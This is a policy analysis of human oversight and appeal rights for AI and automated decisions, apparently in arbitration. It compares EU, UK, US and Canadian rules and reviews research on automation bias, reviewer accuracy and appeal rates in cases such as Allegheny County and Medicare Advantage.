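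Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

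The Act also requires the user organisation to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the public authority that supervises the market, which can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system.

It is unclear how this would work for the late-delivery fault in the first section, where an update made 80 out of 200 awards wrong each week. The Act sets no error rate at which an operator must stop, and people may disagree about whether wrongly losing a small claim threatens a fundamental right. Somebody would also have to notice the fault, and an overseer who sees one file at a time might see no reason to use a working stop button.

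Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to a new decision. The subcontractor in the previous section, whose claim failed because the AI overlooked a definition, might learn that it lost for lack of written notice, but it would still need some way to have the mistake corrected.

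*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that people also need evidence about how a system behaves. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of them resolved. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, compared with 1 of the 11 where they obtained none.

The gap probably exaggerates the value of access, and Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes. One researcher did all the coding, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Those challengers probably had stronger cases to begin with. The collection may also miss confidential arbitrations.

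Stewart's remedy is to let people change the input and see whether the result changes. The subcontractor could resubmit its file, edited to say that the notice was sent by post instead of email. If it then won, it would know where to look for the mistake. If the system used a language model, the subcontractor would have to run each version several times, because the answer may change even when the file doesn't.

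None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk category, so people probably can't use it before then either. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and regulators will presumably argue about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

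### Britain, the United States and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules on automated decision-making, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For most decisions, an operator no longer has to fit one of the three EU exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law is stricter about sensitive data such as health records, so a service could more easily automate a dispute over a purchase than one over an injury.

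The closest American equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies whose AI is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get timely human review and have a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

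The duty to stop depends on whether the agency has followed the required practices, and the memorandum sets no maximum error rate. So an agency could follow every required practice and still run a system that gets one type of case wrong. Monitoring should reveal that fault, but only if the agency checks accuracy separately for each type of case.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, requires more human involvement as the stakes rise. Departments score each system on a questionnaire and place it in one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels can decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Departments must also monitor outcomes, publish information on how effective the system is, and tell people how to challenge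 a decision. High-impact systems need a backup plan in case they become unavailable, which would also make it easier to turn one off deliberately.

Neither set of government rules binds a private arbitration service, but Canada's levels would be easy to copy. A provider could let software decide $200 disputes and require a human decision in any dispute that might bankrupt a party.

### How the rules compare

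| Rule | Who may ask for a person? | What must that person be able to do? | Who may stop the system? | Must anyone measure whether the safeguard works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An individual subject to a solely automated decision | Reconsider and change the decision | The operator, or a data protection regulator | No |
| UK rules since 2026 | An individual subject to a solely automated decision | Reconsider and change the decision | The operator, or the data protection regulator | No |
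| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Nobody, though people can ask for an explanation | Understand, override and interrupt the system | The operator, the provider or a public authority | Providers must monitor the system, but needn't count the errors that overseers miss |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | People affected by a federal agency's decision, where appropriate | Review the decision in time to help | The agency | Agencies must test and monitor the AI, but needn't count the errors that reviewers miss |
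| Canada's directive | Anyone with an existing right to challenge the decision | Make the final decision at the upper two impact levels | The department | Departments must monitor outcomes, but needn't count the errors that reviewers miss |

In Europe, the right to human intervention and the power to stop the system come mostly from different laws. The GDPR gives individuals the right to human intervention, but only a regulator can halt a service under it, by using its general power to ban the use of personal data. The AI Act gives operators a stop button and sometimes requires them to use it, but it gives the losing party no human appeal. A consumer who suspects that the same fault has affected thousands of other people can complain to a regulator, but none of these rules lets them halt the service.

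None of the five requires a blind audit or any other count of the errors that reviewers miss. A European arbitration service could have qualified reviewers, full records and a working stop button, and still not know how many wrong awards its reviewers catch.

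## Can reviewers tell when the machine is wrong?

Reviewers have caught machine errors when they could check the machine's answer against information it lacked, such as the contents of a phone call. When they had only the material the machine had used, their corrections often failed to improve the results. Laws that require human review mostly assume that it works. Ben Green, the best-known critic of that assumption, wrote about governments, not arbitration.

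### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

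Green bases the first claim on experiments and field studies. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-scoring tools, typically to detain defendants the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green thinks the difficulty of the task is partly responsible. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

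Green's example for the second claim is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the tool but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate even if a judge makes the final decision. Human oversight also shifts blame to the people using the tool. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators.

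Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that everyone assumes human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that people can oversee this particular system. It would test the oversight with lay people in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

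The last step has no obvious equivalent in private arbitration, because no city council approves a private arbitration service. The evidence requirement would be easy to apply, though. A company deciding whether to put an AI arbitration clause in its contracts could ask the provider how many wrong drafts its arbitrators catch, and refuse to sign without an answer.

Green's first claim may be too strong for arbitration, though. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish forecasts like this from diagnoses, where the truth already exists and a person could in principle find it. Arbitration is closer to diagnosis. If the machine misjudges whether a contract counts email as written notice, an arbitrator can catch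 the mistake by reading the contract. But much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots and doctors, who also do diagnostic work, and they often didn't look for answers they could have found.

### Many changes, no improvement

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which reviewers changed most of the machine outputs they saw, and the results got slightly worse. The usual fear is the opposite, that reviewers will approve everything.

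The 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, estimated how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject and family background, along with a recommended estimate from a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the recommendation. The other 184 could adjust it, and did so 63% of the time. Their final estimates were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't adjust.

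The reviewers were also slightly worse at spotting the recommendations that most needed changing. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles off. Reviewers adjusted 60% of the recommendations with large errors and 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the recommendations with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

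This probably happened because the participants had the same nine facts as the model. Carelessness is a less likely reason, since they earned more for accurate answers. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well, nothing on the screen indicated it. The largest errors were probably the cases with the most misleading profiles, where the recommendation looked sensible. Reviewers of Chinese refund disputes are in a similar position because they get the same forged photograph as the software.

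Participants also didn't learn how accurate their estimates were, so they couldn't improve with practice. Most arbitrators don't get this feedback either, and may never hear whether an award they signed was right.

### Trusting the machine, or trusting any adviser

People may defer to an algorithm no more readily than to a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have made participants follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

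They also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants.

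These results are more encouraging for human review than Green's survey, but the contradicting evidence was right next to the prediction, which made the task easier. An arbitrator usually has to find such evidence, perhaps deep in a long exhibit, without knowing that it exists.

Selective adherence would be hard to detect in arbitration because the reviewer would still appear to be working carefully. An arbitrator who believes that subcontractors pad their invoices might check every draft in a subcontractor's favour line by line, but approve drafts against subcontractors without the same scrutiny. The service would then have a reasonable number of corrections, nearly all of them against subcontractors. The evidence from Dutch civil servants gives some reason to hope that professionals resist this, though the evidence from American judges gives less.

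### Rare errors are easy to miss

Even a reviewer with good evidence has to stay alert, and that becomes harder as errors become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

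*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same problem in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and calls it stubborn. In a second set of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only one helped, which was to show participants bursts of images with frequent targets and then tell them how they had done. That remedy also produced more false alarms.

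In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, it makes sense that slower responses didn't help, since a person whose mind is wandering can spend longer on a search without paying more attention to it.

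Reading a reasoned award is different from scanning an image, so these miss rates may not carry over. But if a service gets 3% of its drafts wrong, errors are well within the range that counts as rare, and an arbitrator who concentrates on a draft will nearly always find nothing wrong with it.

False alarms also matter more as the model improves, because there are more good drafts to spoil and fewer bad ones to fix. The service from the first section handles 2,000 disputes a week, with half an hour of review for each. The table compares its model, which gets 3% of drafts wrong, with one that gets 0.3% wrong. It assumes that reviewers catch 70% of the first model's errors and 50% of the second's, which are rarer, and that they wrongly change 1% of correct drafts from either model.

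| | Model wrong in 3% of cases | Model wrong in 0.3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts a week | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers correct | 42 | 3 |
| Correct drafts that reviewers spoil | 19 | 20 |
| Wrong awards after review | 37 | 23 |
| Hours of review for each error corrected | 24 | 333 |

With the weaker model, review cuts the number of wrong awards from 60 to 37. With the better one, it raises the number from 6 to 23. In general, review reduces errors only if

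Human review reduces the total number of wrong decisions when reviewers correct more wrong drafts than they spoil right ones: (share of drafts that are wrong) × (share of those that reviewers correct) > (share of drafts that are right) × (share of those that reviewers spoil).

At a 3% error rate, the reviewers in the table can spoil about 2.2% of good drafts before they do net harm. At 0.3%, the limit falls to 0.15%, or about one in 665. The assumed rates are invented, and a careful arbitrator may well spoil fewer than 1%. But an operator that doesn't know its own rates can't tell which column of the table applies to it.

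How often a reviewer sees a systematic failure depends on how the operator distributes the files. The 80 wrong late-delivery decisions in the first section are 4% of the week's files, so a reviewer given a random mix would see one in about every 25 files. A reviewer given only late-delivery claims would find 40% of the drafts wrong, and would probably notice the problem on the first morning.

### The Allegheny fault

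The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searched administrative records and produced a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without an investigation.

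Some of the scores were wrong because the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zeros where the records contained information, such as a family's earlier contact with the child-welfare service. The county later disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been. They then analysed the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

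The workers used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

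The 57% figure may overstate how often false flags misled the workers. A "mistaken" flag is one that the tool would not have displayed with correct inputs, so some of those families might have had a true score just below the threshold and good reason for a visit. Still, the figure is only nine points below the rate for all flagged cases. The workers were much better at noticing danger that the tool had missed than at dismissing danger that it had exaggerated. That bias is sensible in child protection, where a child can die if a case is missed. In arbitration, neither error is safer, because wrongly awarding $90,000 to a subcontractor harms the other party as much as wrongly refusing it harms the subcontractor.

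These workers had three advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, which was not an input to the tool. They could open the county's records, where a family's history was still correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. And they had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to reach a decision without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

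A university study also suggests that outside information matters. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that identified students in need of help. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

An arbitrator in a documents-only case has no phone call to draw on and knows only what is in the file, which the AI has also processed. The arbitrator can still compare the draft with the original documents, as the Allegheny workers compared the score with the original records, but loses that advantage by reading only the AI's summaries.

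Even the Allegheny workers, who were good reviewers with better information than most, don't seem to have diagnosed the systematic failure. They limited the damage by correcting one family's case after another, but nothing in the published account shows that they realized the database queries were broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted this if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. But they might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

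### A score that made little difference

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent experiment in which experts were hard to sway. The researchers worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different past data, and the models predicted applicants' chances of admission about equally well. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw.

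If the officers had followed the score, applicants with the luckier score would have been admitted more often. Their admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would still have raised their chances by about a quarter.

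The officers could also use essays and recommendation letters, and the university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. Nobody had asked them to approve or reject a recommendation. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it sensibly and discounted small differences. They also warn that the result doesn't show the officers performing oversight. Neither model had made any known errors for the officers to catch.

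A draft award is much harder to disregard than the score from 1 to 10 given to an admissions officer, because it contains a result and reasons and is ready to sign. An arbitrator who ignores the draft has to write a new one, which is extra work that an admissions officer who ignores the score doesn't face.

### Checking what a language model wrote

Written reasons could help a reviewer, because each step is something to check. They could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

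Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors could tell when AI advice was wrong in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but was free to ignore them and use their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

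*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, compared two AI tools by having law students complete six legal tasks. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced deeper analysis, but some of the model's fabrications remained in the work they handed in. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, handed in about as many fabrications as students who used no AI. The groups were presumably equally diligent, so the difference came mainly from the tool. Current models are far better than o1-preview and invent fewer sources, so reviewers have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors are probably less obvious.

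A steady bias is even harder to notice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were similarly qualified, so no single recommendation looked absurd. Similarly, an arbitrator reviewing one award at a time could approve hundreds of drafts that slightly favour whichever side writes more, each of which might be defensible.

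These participants were doctors, students and members of the public, so the results are only a rough guide to how experienced arbitrators would perform with days to spend on a file. The doctors are the most worrying comparison, because they were professionals working in their own field and knew the AI could be wrong.

### An override doesn't prove that the machine was wrong

When a reviewer and a machine disagree, the reviewer is sometimes wrong, and this will happen more often as models improve. Counting every disagreement as a caught error therefore overstates how many errors reviewers catch.

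Suppose physicists review a model's calculations before release by comparing them with their own solutions. Three of the model's answers differ from theirs, and in all three cases the physicists made the mistake. If they trust their own work, they will replace three correct answers with incorrect ones and record each replacement as a success for human oversight.

Arbitrators often can't settle a disagreement by redoing a calculation, as physicists can. If a contract requires delivery within a "reasonable time", one competent arbitrator may allow three weeks and another five. An arbitrator who changes the AI's five weeks to three has not necessarily corrected an error. To find out which overrides are improvements, an operator would need a blind audit of the same cases, and even the auditors might disagree.

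A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only about two in ten prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings. But a 20% chance of reoffending could still be much higher than most prisoners' risk, in which case agreeing with a high-risk rating would not be a mistake.

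Some regulators treat a reviewer's constant agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that they are effectively asking for regular overrides from people who tend to override badly. An arbitration service worried about Article 22 could encourage its arbitrators to override more drafts, which would make it look better supervised but might make its awards worse.

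### When review before release has worked

Reviewers do better if they decide before they see the machine's answer. In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. In the third case, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

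The advantage didn't last. After the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong rating, only 43% of them gave the right final verdict. Only 25 of the 150 participants across both groups fully accepted the AI's rating. Many others chose "medium" guilt, which matched neither the evidence nor the AI's rating. The second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, confirmed that seeing the AI's rating early affects people's judgment. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who saw the AI's rating first.

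But in the two cases where the AI was right, only 35% of the people who judged alone got both right, compared with 63% of those who saw its rating first. Because hiding the machine's answer removes its help as well as its mistakes, the method is most useful where the machine is least accurate. The reviewer's first judgement also has to be considered in the final decision. For example, an arbitrator could write down who should win and why before opening the draft, then explain any change of mind.

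The AAA's process goes partway toward this. The arbitrator works on the case summaries before the award is drafted, but the AI writes those summaries, and the rules don't require the arbitrator to record a provisional decision. Recording one need not eliminate the time saved. In the earlier example of a 20-hour case, the arbitrator who saved 35% still spent 8 hours reading and 4 deciding, and could do both before seeing the draft.

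Reviewers also need to be able to decide cases without the machine. The AAA's current arbitrators can, because they built their careers deciding cases themselves. Someone who joins the roster in 2035 may have spent ten years editing the machine's drafts, and the question De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about newly hired hotline workers will apply to them.

Disagreeing with the machine also has to be practical for the reviewer. The Allegheny workers rejected about a third of the mandatory flags even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle doesn't stop a confident reviewer. An arbitrator on a flat fee faces a different obstacle, because rejecting a draft could mean a day of unpaid work.

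Involving a person is not enough to ensure that errors are caught. In Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system, cases with some human involvement had fewer errors than fully automated ones, but still had a great many. A $90,000 construction dispute can meet most of the conditions for useful review: the original documents are available, the arbitrator is experienced, and enough money is at stake to pay for a proper reading. A dispute over a $40 refund usually can't, because the reviewer has the same photograph as the software, a few minutes to look at it, and several hundred more cases waiting.

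## How many wrong decisions does a right of appeal correct?

A right of appeal probably corrects a minority of wrong decisions, unless appealing is easy and the losing party can see what went wrong. Appeals have one big advantage over routine review, because the objecting party tells the reviewer where to look. But they can't correct a wrong decision that nobody challenges. In one of the best-documented appeal systems, in American health insurance, people appeal only about one refusal in nine.

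### The appeal formula

The share of errors that appeals correct is the chance that a wronged party appeals, multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds:

share of errors corrected = (share of wronged parties who appeal) × (share of their appeals that succeed)

After its faulty update, the service in the first section makes 134 wrong decisions a week. If 12% of the wronged parties appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 9.6% of the errors, or about 13, and the other 121 stand. Appeals correct about 8 of the 80 wrong late-delivery decisions, and the service makes another 80 the following week.

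Because the two shares multiply, the operator can correct the most additional errors by raising the smaller one. Doubling the number of wronged parties who appeal would raise the number of corrected errors from 13 to 26, while upholding every justified appeal would raise it only to 16.

### Fees, deadlines and reasons

A party who thinks only about money will appeal if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning, is more than the fee plus the value of their time. Suppose the fee is $50 and an appeal takes two hours, which the party values at $20 each. In a $200 dispute, appealing makes sense if the chance of winning is above 45%. In a $40 dispute, it doesn't make sense even for someone certain to win. Refunding the fee to successful appellants wouldn't help much in the smaller dispute, because the two hours alone are worth $40.

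Short appeal deadlines do the most damage when a fault is systematic, because parties may not learn of the fault until the deadline has passed. The late-delivery fault in the first section ran for five weeks before the halt. If parties had ten business days to appeal, about 240 of the 400 wronged parties would already have missed the deadline when the operator announced the fault. The operator could avoid this by restarting the appeal period on the day of the announcement.

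Clear reasons for a decision help a wronged party spot the error. A subcontractor whose claim failed for "no written notice" can look for the email that gave notice, whereas "claim not established" gives them nothing to check. Clear reasons may also discourage appeals from people who deserved to lose, and do so more selectively than a fee. But a language model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong decision, and the losing party may believe it.

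Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail: people don't know why they lost, can't check the explanation, have nowhere to take their evidence, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and get no correction. Most rules on explanation address only the first.

The table shows how the design of an appeal process might change the result. The percentages are invented.

| Appeal process | Wronged parties who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Errors corrected, out of 134 |
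|---|---|---|---|
| $50 fee, 30 days, brief reasons | 12% | 80% | 13 |
| Same, but with a $100 fee | 6% | 80% | 6 |
| Same as the first row, but with 10 days to appeal | 9% | 80% | 10 |
| $50 fee, 30 days, reasons that cite the decisive evidence | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| No fee, 30 days, reasons that cite the decisive evidence | 40% | 85% | 46 |

Even the most generous process in the table leaves 88 wrong decisions in place each week.

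### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the most complete recent figures. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.3% of all refusals, or some 380,000, while 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

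KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the reversal rate for 2025 at 67%, but this newer figure can't go into the formula because the insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. It covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% may not be real.

Software doesn't make all these decisions. AI may support a review but can't refuse care by itself, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). So the figures are better evidence of how people respond to a refusal than of how often software is wrong.

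The 9.3% is also a share of all refusals, whereas the formula requires the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct. Calculating that share requires an independent estimate of how many refusals were wrong. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, made one in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and had coding experts, and doctors where necessary, review the files. It estimated that 13% of refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

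Insurers reversed about 3% of the refusals, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong refusal, that is less than a quarter of the 13%. Appeals did not cause all of the reversals, either. One insurer refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for lack of records it already had, then reversed the decision after the inspector general asked for the file.

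A quarter is more than the 9.6% in the running example, perhaps because patients with a good case are more likely to appeal. If 13% of refusals are wrong, an overall appeal rate of 11.5% could mean that 30% of wrongly refused patients appeal and only about 9% of the others do. On the 2024 figures, appeals could have corrected about 70% of the errors if the error rate was still 13% and every reversal went to a wrongly refused patient. That seems far too optimistic, since many successful appeals supply documents that were missing the first time.

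### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the inspector general's sample, 13% of refusals were wrong, but in 2019 insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. Using the reversal rate to estimate the share of all refusals that were wrong would give a figure about six times as high as the sample's.

The running example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that 12% of the 134 wronged parties appeal, along with 3% of the 1,866 parties who lost fairly. Suppose also that reviewers mistakenly side with a tenth of the appellants who lost fairly. The service then receives about 72 appeals a week and reverses 18 decisions, a reversal rate of 26%, although the true error rate is 6.7%.

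Now suppose that 12% of the parties who rightly lost appeal as well. The service receives 240 appeals and the reversal rate falls to 15%, although the machine has made the same decisions. The reviewers do net harm, because they still correct 13 wrong decisions but now overturn 22 correct ones.

In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and supplies in 2022, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF. They appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of the time. One explanation is that only people with strong cases bothered to appeal over equipment. But a low appeal rate doesn't always go with a high success rate. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, 51%.

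An appeal can also succeed because it adds documents missing from the original file. At Duly Health and Care, a large Illinois medical practice, about 60% of the refusals reversed on appeal came from administrative errors such as missing records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). If the doctor forgot to send a scan, the insurer may have decided correctly on the file it had. The patient still needed the appeal, but the reversal doesn't show that the original reviewer, human or machine, made a mistake.

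The next level of appeal also affects the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this may encourage insurers to review their refusals closely at the first appeal, which would help explain why they reverse so many. In Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, which have no automatic outside review, the 2025 reversal rates were 47% and 43%. An arbitration service that sent every rejected appeal to an outside panel might likewise reverse more decisions itself because it reviewed them more closely, which would be a good sign.

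A very high reversal rate should still worry an operator. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* looks at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17 of every 100 refusals. If the 82 that nobody appealed were half as likely to be wrong, they would include about 39 more errors, and appeals would have corrected about 30% of the total. The inspector general was also concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

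### Who doesn't appeal

Many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times. Others can't easily wait for the result. Appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing homes, which lose business when insurers deny coverage. A patient stuck in hospital may give up and go home instead.

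People who persist with an appeal often have a lot at stake. Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare cancer, kept appealing after her insurer repeatedly refused to pay for a liver transplant. She won with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the transplant in May 2026. Few people would make that effort over a late parcel, but AI could reduce the effort required for both good and hopeless appeals.

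The type of harm also affects who objects. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems. Individuals usually acted after an immediate personal loss, while campaign groups took up harms that were spread thinly or hard to trace. The study can't show how many people stayed silent, because somebody had objected in every case. But it is consistent with the example of a model that slightly favours longer submissions, where each losing party sees a close case and has no particular reason to suspect the software.

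### Appeals against social media platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave it up or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform and go to an independent dispute body. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

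Very few users take a dispute beyond the platform. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision in 39.1% of cases, but users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, or about one for every 1,800 rejected complaints.

Cost can't be the main reason, because the outside bodies must be free or charge only a nominal fee. Thomas Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), he writes that most people had no idea such bodies existed when the centre opened in late 2024. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had begun to accept more kinds of dispute. So abolishing the fee for an arbitration appeal won't achieve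 much if the losing party doesn't know it can appeal.

The success rates before these bodies look spectacular until one separates out the defaults. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 10,200 decisions, and users won 88% of them. But 72% of all the decisions were automatic wins, which the centre gave users because the platform hadn't supplied the content in question. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded cases but in 72.1% of those it reviewed in substance, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

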